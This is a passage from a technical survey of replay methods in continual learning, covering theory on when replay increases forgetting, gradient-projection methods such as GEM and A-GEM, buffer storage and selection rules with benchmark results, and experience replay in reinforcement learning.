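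The construction uses three inputs. x₁ appears in every task except the last, x₂ appears in only one earlier task, and the last task introduces x₃. x₁ and x₃ are at right angles, while x₂ overlaps with both. Learning x₃ without replay increases the error only on x₂. Because x₂ belongs to one task, its effect on the average error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Replaying x₂ while learning x₃ removes that error but creates one on x₁, which appears in nearly all the tasks.

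In that theorem, an adversary chose the stored sample. The second main result covers replayed samples drawn at random from the first of two tasks, with forgetting measured on fresh samples from that task. For suitable pairs of tasks, replay still increases forgetting on average. The general version requires the model to have enough weights, and the number of replayed samples can grow in proportion to the number of weights. A separate proof covers models with only three weights.

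The angle between the tasks explains how this can happen. In a simplified case, each task leaves exactly one direction of the weights undetermined, and the two directions are at an angle φ. After the first task, the remaining weight error lies along the first task's undetermined direction, where that task cannot detect it. Training on the second task shrinks this error to a fraction cos φ and turns it into the second task's undetermined direction. The first task can detect a fraction sin φ of what is left, so its squared error is proportional to

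sin²φ · cos²φ

Forgetting is zero when the angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°. It is 0.03 at 10° and 0.10 at 20°, and it peaks at 0.25 at 45°. Replayed samples determine the weights in some of the directions that the second task leaves open. If the angle is small, a few random samples can widen it towards 45° and so increase forgetting. Enough samples determine the weights fully and eliminate forgetting.

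Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also find that replay cannot hurt if there would be no forgetting without it, for example when the tasks are at right angles. It also cannot hurt on average, over random choices of the correct weights, when the smallest angle between the two tasks' undetermined directions is at least 45°. They note that a related 2024 analysis by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, which draws every task at random, finds that forgetting always falls as replay increases if all tasks share one correct function. Replay therefore does harm only when tasks are related in a particular way, but this could plausibly occur because the harmful pairs are close together.

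Revisiting complete tasks is safer than replaying fragments of them. Evron and colleagues prove that if a model with d weights cycles through T tasks k times, forgetting is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k, which approaches zero as k grows.

Experiments by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suggest that replay can increase forgetting in neural networks as well as in linear models. A network with one hidden layer, trained on tasks built from their proof, forgot more with a few replayed samples than with none, but forgetting fell as the number of samples grew. They also trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits. When it learned to separate 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned to separate 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two samples significantly increased average forgetting over 80 runs, and replay began to help only at four samples.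 They suspect that because 0 and 6 have similar shapes, the network's ability to separate them is sensitive to which samples are replayed.

In another test, the network learned ordinary digits, then learned the same digits rotated by 45° while replaying one of the original samples. Replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a 5 made little difference on average and increased forgetting in many individual runs. The harm in these digit experiments appeared with only one or two replayed samples, far fewer than a typical buffer holds. People show a similar effect, called retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some members of a category makes the others harder to remember.

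### Using stored samples to constrain the update

Based on the first-order formula, a program can also use a buffer to check each planned step. It computes g_old from the stored samples and changes the step only if the two conflict. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced this method, known as GEM, in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They wrote that training directly on the stored samples would obviously overfit them, meaning that the network would memorise those samples without keeping the abilities they represent. They did not test plain replay.

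GEM stores the most recent samples from each task and computes a separate gradient g_k for every earlier task k. If the new gradient g has a non-negative inner product with all of them, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it replaces g with the closest vector that satisfies every constraint:

minimise ½ · |g − g̃|² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

GEM adjusts its weight updates by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. Solving it directly would involve one variable per weight, more than a million in the paper's image network, so GEM uses an equivalent form with only one variable per earlier task. The method allows losses on earlier tasks to fall, so later learning can improve performance on them.

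Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) reached an average final accuracy of 86% on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each rotated by a different angle, after one pass through 1,000 samples per task. Plain sequential training reached 53%. With GEM, accuracy on earlier tasks ended five points higher than when the network had first learned them.

GEM must compute a gradient for every earlier task at every step, which becomes slow. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with one. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, draws a random batch from the whole buffer and computes its gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, the update becomes

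g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] · g_ref

A-GEM's projection removes the part of g that points against g_ref. The result equals the replay step g + λ*·g_ref, where λ* is the harm-cancelling weight derived above. A-GEM is therefore a form of replay that chooses λ at every step, using zero when the gradients agree and the smallest value that cancels the harm when they conflict. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) similarly describes it as a rule for weighting the new and replayed gradients.

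The table gives the results of Chaudhry and colleagues on two sequences of tasks, each learned in one pass. Permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels of the digit images differently for each task, and Split CIFAR divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into groups of five. The methods stored 250 samples per task for Permuted MNIST and 65 for Split CIFAR.

| Method | Permuted MNIST accuracy | Training time | Split CIFAR accuracy | Training time |
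|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 47.9% | 186 s | 42.9% | 105 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 477 s | 62.3% | 449 s |
| Joint training | 95.3% | – | 68.3% | – |

A-GEM matched GEM's accuracy in a fraction of the training time. "Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM" reports a speed-up of about 100 times, but the training times in its table differ by factors of only 7 and 12. A-GEM's single constraint protects average performance over old tasks, so one task can get worse while others improve. GEM prevents this, at least on its stored samples, but with many tasks it had to correct almost every training step.

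Both methods prevent further damage but do not repair existing damage. The two-weight example shows this with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. At the first step on B, g_ref is zero, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged and the output for A rises to 1.05. Every later step conflicts with A, and the projection removes the part that would change the output for A. Training ends at the weights (1, 0.05), which give the correct answer for B but leave the answer for A at 1.05. Plain replay would bring it back to 1.

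### Aligning the gradients

GEM and A-GEM respond to conflicts as they arise. Riemer and colleagues wanted to train networks in which new samples conflict less with old ones to begin with. For two samples i and j with gradients g_i and g_j, they proposed to minimise

L_i + L_j − α · (g_i · g_j)

The last term lowers the objective at weights where learning one sample also helps the other. Minimising it directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so their method, Meta-Experience Replay (MER), relies on a side effect of training on samples one at a time.

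Suppose the network takes a gradient step of size α on sample 1 and then one on sample 2. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights. The first step shifts the weights, so the gradient for the second step is approximately g₂ − α·H₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second loss. Averaged over both orders of the samples, the correction is −(α/2)·(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). The expression in brackets is the gradient of the inner product g₁ · g₂, so the two steps together lower both losses and increase this inner product.

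MER mixes each new sample with random samples from the buffer, trains on them one by one, and then moves the weights only part of the way from their starting values to their final ones. This allows the individual steps to be large, which strengthens the alignment effect, while keeping the overall change small.

To check whether this worked, Riemer and colleagues measured the inner product between the gradient of each new sample and those of five random past samples. It averaged −0.57 with plain replay and +0.04 with MER on permuted digits, and −1.65 and +0.02 on rotated digits. On average, new samples interfered with old ones under plain replay and helped them very slightly under MER. The inner product also depends on the lengths of the gradients, so only the change of sign clearly reflects their directions. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language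 Models* later applied the idea to language models.

### How plain replay compares

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019), from a team again led by Chaudhry, tested the approach that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had dismissed. Plain replay from a very small buffer did better than methods designed for continual learning, including GEM and A-GEM, and took little more computation than ordinary training. Training repeatedly on the same few samples did not harm performance on unseen samples from the old tasks. The constrained methods underfitted the data because they never trained directly on the buffer, which is consistent with the leftover error in the two-weight example.

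A comparison by Riemer and colleagues suggests that the buffer's contents explain part of the difference. GEM normally keeps the latest samples of each task. Their own replay method used a random buffer, in which every sample seen so far is equally likely to be included. They tested both methods with both kinds of buffer. The table shows average final percentage accuracy over 20 tasks for total buffer sizes of 5,120, 500 and 200 samples.

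| Method | Rotated digits: 5,120 | 500 | 200 | Permuted digits: 5,120 | 500 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM, latest samples | 87.6 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 83.0 | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| GEM, random samples | 87.2 | 77.3 | 69.0 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 68.9 |
| Plain replay, latest samples | 86.8 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain replay, random samples | 87.8 | 77.8 | 70.7 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| MER, no extra weight on new sample | 88.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 84.7 | 75.9 | 70.3 |
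| MER, extra weight on new sample | 89.6 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |

When both methods used random buffers, plain replay beat GEM by less than two points in every comparison, so GEM's quadratic program brought no measurable advantage over training on the stored samples. Changing GEM's buffer made a larger difference, adding 13.5 points on permuted digits with 200 samples.

MER improves on plain replay, most of all with small buffers, but the source of the gain is less clear. The best version also gives the new sample extra weight. Without that weight, its lead with a 200-sample buffer shrinks from 6.7 to 3.0 points on rotated digits and from 3.9 to 0.8 on permuted ones. The inner products were measured on the version without the extra weight, so turning average interference into slight transfer accompanied only modest improvements in accuracy. Plain replay retained most of its accuracy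 despite strongly negative inner products. The formula allows this because the λ·|g_old|² term can outweigh the remaining conflict.

Hess and colleagues tried combining replay with gradient projection. GEM constrains only the gradient of the new task's loss. They argued that the constraint should apply to the gradient of the combined replay loss, so that the network trains on its buffer and also avoids the temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks when each new task begins. Earlier research had found low-loss paths between the old solution and the joint one, which suggested that the drop should be avoidable. In their preregistered experiments, the combination showed no clear and consistent benefit.

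### What the generalization bounds establish

Replay lowers the loss on stored samples, but what matters is performance on old data outside the buffer. A generalization bound limits the gap between the average loss on the training samples and the expected loss on new samples from the same sources. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, derive one for a network trained on m stored and n new samples:

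|gap| ≤ average of √( 2σ² · I / (m + n) )

The average is over random choices of the buffer. The term I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training samples, which measures how much the weights reveal about those samples. The theorem assumes that the loss is rarely far from its mean, with σ measuring its spread. It also assumes that the stored samples are chosen at random and independently of the final weights, which is hard to reconcile with training the weights on those samples.

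Wen and colleagues prove that a larger buffer does not tighten the bound on the gap. The factor 1/√(m + n) shrinks as the buffer grows, but the quantity I grows at least fast enough to cancel the benefit, so the bound is tightest with a single stored sample. They take this as support for replaying a small set of exemplars rather than everything.

That conclusion does not follow, because a network can have a small gap and still perform poorly. If the weights do not depend on the data, the mutual information is zero and so is the bound, however bad the predictions are. In the comparison above, plain replay on rotated digits rose from 70.7% to 87.8% as the buffer grew from 200 samples to 5,120. The training average also counts every sample equally, so with 1,000 new samples and 100 stored ones, the old tasks make up only 9% of it.

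*Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task equal weight and splits the gap into two parts. Drift arises because a few stored samples stand in for all the old data. The stored inputs are fixed, but the network's internal representation of them changes as the network trains and adapts to those particular samples. Their representation can then differ from that of other old data, and the difference can grow from layer to layer. Dependence arises because the network trains on the same samples many times, which ties the final weights to them even where no internal representation is involved.

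The analysis assumes independent samples within each task and a buffer that holds the same number of random samples from every earlier task, but it assumes nothing about how the tasks relate to one another. Gong and colleagues offer the two parts as diagnostics, for instance to identify which layer of a network to stabilise, and do not claim a numerically tighter bound. They report that the gap in their experiments changed with buffer size as the theory predicts.

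## Choosing which samples to store and replay

The analysis by Gong and colleagues takes the contents of the buffer as given. A program that learns from a stream has to build its buffer as it goes, often without knowing how long the stream will be or which classes are still to come. It needs one rule for choosing which samples to store and another for choosing which stored samples to replay.

### One training step

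Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, train image classifiers with 32 new and 8 old samples per step and a buffer of up to 5,120 samples. A step has five parts:

1. A batch A of new samples arrives from the stream.
2. The program draws a batch B of old samples from the buffer.
3. It computes a loss on each batch and adds the two: L(θ) = L_new(θ; A) + L_replay(θ; B).
4. It changes the weights once, using the gradient of this sum.
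5. It applies the storage rule to the new samples, keeping or discarding each one and, if the buffer is full, removing an old sample for each one it keeps.

*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) draws old chunks of text from the buffer before storing new ones, so that the replay loss depends only on earlier data. If the program stored the new chunks first, it could replay copies of the chunks it was already training on.

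The weight of the old data, λ, depends on how the program averages the losses as well as on the batch sizes. If it averages each loss over its own batch, λ is 1 and each of the 8 old samples counts four times as much as a new one. If it averages over all 40 samples, the replay fraction is 20% and λ is 1/4.

### Reservoir sampling

The standard storage rule is reservoir sampling, which keeps a random subset of a stream of unknown length. For a buffer with M slots, it works as follows:

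1. Store the first M samples.
2. When the nth sample arrives, with n greater than M, draw a whole number r between 1 and n, each equally likely.
3. If r is at most M, put the new sample in slot r and discard the sample that was there. Otherwise discard the new sample.

After n samples, each of them is in the buffer with probability M/n. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at n = M, when the buffer contains everything. Suppose it holds after n samples. Sample n + 1 enters with probability M/(n + 1), as required. An earlier sample is in the buffer with probability M/n, and it loses its slot only if r equals that slot's number, which has probability 1/(n + 1). Its probability of still being there is therefore

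(M/n) · (1 − 1/(n + 1)) = (M/n) · (n/(n + 1)) = M/(n + 1)

The rule takes almost no computation. A buffer of 1,000 slots replaces a stored sample about 1,000 · ln(50) ≈ 3,900 times over a stream of 50,000 samples, and does so less often as the stream goes on.

*SLE-FNO* (2026) describes the result as an unbiased random subset of everything observed so far, which requires no information about task boundaries. For fixed weights, the average loss on this subset is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the whole stream, but this no longer holds once the network has trained on the buffer.

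Storing samples at random can also waste space. *Towards Lifelong Aerial Autonomy* (2026) notes that a reservoir may keep near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames from an aircraft's camera.

### Three buffers and a rare class

Suppose a stream brings ten classes, one after another, to a buffer with 200 slots. Nine classes have 1,100 samples each, and the fifth to arrive has only 100. A first-in-first-out buffer always discards its oldest sample. A class-balanced buffer makes room by discarding a random sample from whichever class holds the most slots. The table shows the expected contents at the end of the stream.

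| Storage rule | Rare class | Last class | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Reservoir | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Class-balanced | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first-in-first-out buffer has the same weakness as Ratcliff's rehearsal buffer, because it holds only the most recent data. It would work as well as the reservoir on a thoroughly shuffled stream, but such a stream would leave little need for replay. The reservoir reproduces the stream's class imbalance and has a 13% chance of ending with no samples of the rare class. If the program replays ten samples per step, the rare class appears on average once every ten steps with the reservoir and once every step with the class-balanced buffer. Balancing takes only two of the 22 slots from each common class.

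A program can also correct the imbalance when it draws samples, by first choosing a class at random and then a sample from that class. With the reservoir in this example, it would replay each of the two rare samples 11 times as often as any common one. This method cannot help a class that has no samples left in the buffer.

Dai and colleagues tested balanced storage and balanced drawing on CIFAR-100, using a stream in which the most frequent class of each task had ten times as many samples as the least frequent. Final accuracy was 9.4% with a reservoir and uniform drawing. Balanced storage raised it to 11.3%, balanced drawing to 11.2%, and the two together to 11.4%, so either correction alone gave nearly all the gain. When every class had the same number of samples, the four results were between 18.8% and 19.4%. All these accuracies are low because the network started from random weights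 and made a single pass through the data.

Some buffers that researchers describe as random are not filled by reservoir sampling, so a method that beats a random baseline may not have beaten reservoir sampling. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) reports a random buffer that, after five tasks, held 849 samples from the last task, 127 from the fourth and 24 from the first three together. A reservoir would have held about 200 from each of five equally long tasks. The counts fit a rule by which every new sample overwrites a random slot, so that older samples disappear exponentially. If the last task holds 849 slots, that rule predicts 128 for the fourth task and 23 for the first three.

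### Herding and coverage

Balanced storage determines how many samples each class keeps, but not which ones. Rebuffi and colleagues introduced a widely used answer in 2017 with iCaRL, a method for class-incremental learning. It represents each image by its features, the numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces, and looks for exemplars whose average is close to the average of the whole class. This is called herding. If μ is the mean feature vector of the class and φ(x) the features of image x, the kth exemplar is the image that minimises

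| μ − (1/k) · (φ(x) + sum of the features of the k − 1 exemplars already chosen) |

iCaRL ranks each class's exemplars by the order in which it selected them. A buffer of K samples gives each of t classes K/t places, so when new classes arrive, iCaRL removes the lowest-ranked exemplars from each old class. While learning new classes, the network trains on their images and all the exemplars, using distillation from its previous version to keep its outputs for the old classes stable. To classify a test image, iCaRL ignores the network's final layer and picks the class whose exemplars' average features are closest to the image's features.

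A set of exemplars can match the class mean and still represent the class poorly. Suppose a class has five images, each described by a single feature, with values 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 and a mean of 5. Herding picks 5 first and then 4 and 6. These three reproduce the mean exactly but leave out the two unusual images, 0 and 10.

Coverage methods instead try to keep every image of the class close to at least one exemplar. With the same five values, a greedy program that minimises the total distance from each value to its nearest exemplar also begins with 5, but then adds 0 and 10. The total distance is 2, compared with 8 for the herding set. Coverage has the opposite weakness, since it can fill slots with isolated images that are odd or wrongly labelled. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives less weight to images in very sparse or very crowded regions.

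Both approaches depend on the features they use to measure distance. Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, point out that a classifier's features emphasise the differences that separate the current classes and compress others, some of which may be needed to tell these classes from later ones. Their method, MERS, combines the classifier's features with those of a second network trained without labels. CARES takes its features from a separate, frozen network, so they do not change during training.

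### Gradient diversity and expected interference

Gradient-based sample selection (GSS), from the 2019 paper whose random buffer is described above, chooses samples that affect the weights in different ways. In the three-weight example of the previous section, replay prevented forgetting only when it covered two old items whose gradients were at right angles. A second item with the same gradient direction as the first would have added nothing.

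Maximising diversity over the whole buffer is expensive, so the practical version of GSS works greedily. It computes the gradient g of the loss on each new sample and compares it with the gradients g_j of samples in the buffer. The new sample's score is the highest cosine similarity it finds:

r = max over j of (g · g_j) / (|g| · |g_j|)

A high score marks a sample as redundant. Once the buffer is full, the program picks a stored sample at random as a candidate for removal. The higher the candidate's score, the more likely the new sample is to replace it. *H2C* (2025) describes a traffic prediction system that fills one buffer this way and a second by reservoir sampling.

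GSS needs extra gradient computations for every sample it considers. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) points out that GSS may not discard the least informative sample, because it chooses candidates at random, and that it does nothing to keep the classes balanced.

Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR) changes how the program draws samples and leaves storage alone. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, argued that random drawing is suboptimal and proposed replaying the samples that the coming update would harm most. The program first takes a trial step on the new batch alone, then measures how much this step raises the loss on each candidate x from the buffer:

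θ′ = θ − η · ∇L_new(θ; A)

s(x) = L(θ′; x) − L(θ; x)

MIR returns to the original weights θ, replays the candidates with the highest s, and takes the real step. When the step is small, this selects the samples whose gradients conflict most with the new batch's gradient. *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that these samples typically have similar features to the new ones but different labels. For example, a network learning to recognise lorries would mostly replay buses. Prioritized experience replay in reinforcement learning also ranks stored samples, but by a different score.

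This focus can leave most old classes out of the batch. Dai and colleagues compared MIR with uniform drawing, using a buffer of 5,120 samples and replay batches of 32 for both. On CIFAR-100, MIR's final accuracy was 16.4 points lower, or half that of uniform drawing. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 8.2 points lower. MIR's batches contained an average of 7.4 classes, compared with 21.7 for uniform drawing. The experiment changed both the selection criterion and the mix of classes, so it does not prove that the narrower mix caused the lower accuracy. It also used a loss function that may be unusually sensitive to absent classes, for reasons explained below.

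### Storing the network's earlier outputs

A label records only the correct class, while the network's outputs also record how it ranked the alternatives. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat raw scores, called logits, of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for lorry. These correspond to probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.2%, which show a resemblance to a dog that the label "cat" leaves out.

Dark Experience Replay (DER), which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores the logits z along with each sample when it enters the buffer. Replay then trains the network to reproduce them, which is a form of distillation that needs no copy of the old network. If f_θ(x) stands for the current logits, the loss is

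L(θ) = L_new(θ; A) + α · average over B of |f_θ(x) − z|²

A variant called DER++ adds the ordinary classification loss on replayed samples, using their labels:

L(θ) = L_new(θ; A) + α · average of |f_θ(x) − z|² + β · average of L_class(f_θ(x), y)

Storing logits with the images takes little extra space. An uncompressed CIFAR-100 image takes 3,072 bytes, and its 100 logits, at four bytes each, add 400 bytes, or 13%.

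DER fits each old sample to its own fixed target, the logits recorded for it earlier, so it should depend less on which other classes are in the batch. Dai and colleagues found that drawing samples equally from each class, rather than uniformly at random, changed DER's accuracy by less than 0.1 points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. One drawback is that logits recorded before a class arrived contain no information about it, but the squared error still pulls the network's score for that class back towards its old, arbitrary value.

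### The bias toward new classes

Replay from a small buffer leaves each old class with far fewer training images than each new class. For example, a network that has learned 90 classes of CIFAR-100 might keep 2,000 exemplars and train on ten new classes with 500 images each. Each old class then has about 22 images and makes up 0.3% of the training data, while each new class makes up 7.1%. Raising the replayed share of each batch to 50% reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, because the 90 old classes share one half of the batch and the ten new classes share the other.

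The usual classification loss passes this imbalance on to the predictions. It converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, and then penalises a low probability for the correct class. If the final layer has an adjustable offset for each class, the gradient for the offset of class c is

(sum of the predicted probabilities of c over all training samples) − (number of training samples of class c)

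Training pushes the average predicted probability of each class towards its share of the training data. Old classes are rare in that data, so the network favours new classes when an image is ambiguous, even if all 100 classes are equally common at test time.

ER-ACE, from a 2022 paper by Lucas Caccia and colleagues, corrects this by treating new and replayed samples differently. For replayed samples, the softmax covers all classes. For a new sample with label y, it covers only classes that are in the current batch or that have never appeared before:

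L_new = −log( exp(z_y) / sum of exp(z_c) over classes c in the current batch or not yet seen )

With this mask, new samples no longer push down the logits of absent old classes. The model compares old classes with new ones only during replay, when batches are far less lopsided. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the mask raised accuracy by 5.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.2 on Tiny-ImageNet.

As a side effect of the mask, when an old class is missing from both the new and the replayed batch, nothing raises its logit, while replayed samples of other classes still lower its offset slightly at each step. Dai and colleagues measured this drift on CIFAR-100 and found an average change of −0.002 when a class reappeared in the replay batch within four steps and −0.009 when it was absent for 33 or more.

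Long absences are common even if the program draws classes evenly. With 200 classes in the buffer and 8 in each replay batch, a class returns every 25 steps on average, but the probability that it is absent for more than 100 steps is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. In a test of 3,000 steps, the longest gap was 263. Dai and colleagues replaced the independent draws with a shuffled list of classes, which the program finishes before reshuffling. The average gap stayed at 25 steps, but no gap could exceed 49, which occurs when a class comes first in one pass and last in the next.

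With reservoir storage, the deck improved final accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points across four streams, without additional samples or passes through the network. In a separate test with the mask removed, the gain was not distinguishable from zero. The gain also disappeared for a large pretrained network that replayed 32 samples per step, because its gaps were already short.

Other corrections need repeated training on the same data. BiC, from 2019, learns a small adjustment to the scores of new classes. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced its accuracy of about 54% on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars and many passes through each task. When each sample arrived only once, BiC reached 6.0%, compared with 16.2% for iCaRL and 24.7% for ER-ACE. The three methods differ in more than their corrections, and Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to too little training for the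 networks to fit the data.

### Clever and random selection compared

*Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) states that storing a fixed number of selected samples per class generally does much better than reservoir sampling, because the selected samples are more informative. But storing a fixed number per class also balances the buffer. Shanbhag and colleagues separated the effects of selection and balance on CIFAR-100, using 20 tasks of five classes, one pass through the data and a buffer of only 100 samples. The network was given the task identity with each test image. The table shows average final accuracy over three runs.

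| Selection rule | Equal classes | Unequal classes | Some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Random, equal places per class | 59.5% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
| Herding (iCaRL) | 60.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Coverage over all classes together | 59.8% | 46.3% | 61.4% |
| Coverage, equal places per class | 60.0% | 55.1% | 61.4% |
| CARES | 61.5% | 54.9% | 62.1% |

On the stream with classes of unequal size, giving each class an equal share of the buffer improved random selection by 8.2 points. CARES added only another 2.0. Selecting for coverage without equal shares recovered little of the loss. When the classes were the same size, all the rules scored within 2.5 points of one another, and several varied by about 1.5 points between runs.

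Yanowsky and Weinshall gave every method a class-balanced buffer, so their comparison tests only how each method chooses samples within a class. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten classes and trained an ER-ACE classifier for 100 passes through each group. The table gives accuracy averaged over all ten stages of training.

| Buffer size | Random | Herding | Coverage | MERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
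| 100 | 41.3% | 40.8% | 47.0% | 48.3% |
| 300 | 49.9% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 500 | 53.7% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| 1,000 | 58.9% | 58.8% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| 2,000 | 64.2% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 67.0% |

Herding did no better than random selection here, and with another training method it gained at most 1.5 points. Selecting for coverage beat random selection at every buffer size, but its advantage fell from 5.7 points with 100 samples to 2.1 with 2,000. A larger random sample already contains most of the variety that coverage selection provides. MERS added another 0.6 to 1.5 points, but it requires training a second network from scratch for every group of classes.

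The older selection methods do worse when data arrive in a single pass and the network must tell all classes apart. Shanbhag and colleagues compared complete methods in this setting at equal buffer sizes, averaging final accuracy over 15 runs. GCR, from 2022, selects samples whose combined gradient approximates the gradient of all the data seen so far.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 200 samples | 2,000 | CIFAR-100: 200 | 2,000 | Tiny-ImageNet: 200 | 2,000 |
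|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 32.6% | 49.3% | 11.7% | 20.8% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| GSS | 33.8% | 41.7% | 12.3% | 16.2% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| iCaRL | 38.7% | 39.6% | 11.2% | 12.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| MIR | 21.5% | 46.4% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 38.3% | 49.9% | 10.7% | 24.8% | 4.8% | 16.0% |
| GCR | 42.3% | 52.3% | 14.9% | 22.5% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| CARES | 40.3% | 54.9% | 14.3% | 25.2% | 6.6% | 15.7% |

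With 200 stored samples, GSS did slightly better than plain replay on all three datasets. With 2,000, GSS, iCaRL and MIR all did worse than plain replay. The differences on CIFAR-10 are uncertain because results there varied by up to eight points between runs. On the two harder datasets with 2,000 samples, DER, which stores random samples along with their logits, did about as well as CARES, which chooses its samples carefully.

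CARES also had extra memory and outside training data that plain replay lacked, which may explain part of its advantage. Before each selection, it collects up to 400 new samples in a temporary pool twice the size of the smallest buffer. Its frozen network was trained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny-ImageNet's pictures.

Selection also takes computing time, since the program repeats it throughout the stream. In the task-by-task setting, Shanbhag and colleagues timed complete runs on Tiny-ImageNet with 200 stored samples. CARES took 0.39 hours and herding 0.41. GCR took 2.3 times as long as CARES, and two other methods that use the network's gradients or losses, BCSR and OCS, took 6.8 and 8.8 times as long. On the stream with equal classes, random selection reached 42.1% accuracy, slightly more than GCR (41.5%) and OCS (41.3%). BCSR reached 44.1%, 0.3 points more than herding, which took less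 than a sixth of the time.

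## Experience replay in reinforcement learning

Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so the data change as its behaviour changes. Replay buffers are common in reinforcement learning, but researchers first adopted them mainly for reasons other than forgetting.

### Learning from transitions

At each step, the agent observes a state s, such as a game screen, takes an action a, receives a reward r and reaches the next state s′. These four items form a transition. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

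Q-learning, a method from 1989, estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each transition supplies a new estimate of this quantity, the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error:

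δ = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target that contains the network's own estimate for the next state. The target therefore shifts as the network learns, unlike the fixed label of a photograph in image classification.

### Lin's two accounts of why replay helps

Early agents trained their networks on each transition once and then discarded it. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, called this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly to obtain. In his method, which he named experience replay, agents stored their transitions and trained on them again as if they had just happened.

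Lin also wanted information about rewards to spread faster. Suppose an agent walks through five rooms and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last. All values start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update sets a room's value equal to its target. The first walk changes only the fifth room's value, because each earlier room led to one still valued at zero. The second walk raises the fourth room to 0.9, and the first room gets a value only on the fifth walk. If the agent replays its first walk backwards, a single pass gives the rooms their correct values of 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, from last to first.

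Lin tested replay in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent had to collect 15 pieces of food and avoid four enemies. After each game, the agent replayed some of its last 100 games, starting with 12 and decreasing to 4 as training went on. Replay made learning significantly faster. After 300 games, agents with and without replay performed about equally well in one study, and the gap was narrowing in the other.

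He also set conditions on its use. The laws of the environment must not change quickly, or old experience becomes misleading. The agent should skip actions that its current policy would rarely choose, because training on many bad actions can distort the network's other estimates. It should also avoid replaying one experience too often. If an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time, an agent that keeps replaying one occasion when it escaped the penalty will learn that the action is harmless.

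Lin added the prevention of forgetting to the purposes of replay in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (1993), a few months after the 1992 article. The thesis describes a "re-learning problem" in which a network typically forgets what it learned about an input it has not seen for a while and has to learn it again. An agent that spends a long time exploring one part of its world may lose what it knew about another, and replay lets it refresh that knowledge without going back.

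The buffer in Lin's experiments was poorly suited to this purpose. It kept only the latest 100 games, and his formula for choosing which to replay strongly favoured recent ones. With a full buffer, about 82% of the choices fall on the newer half and 2% on the oldest ten games. If an agent had stayed away from one region for more than 100 games, the buffer would have held no experience of that region to replay.

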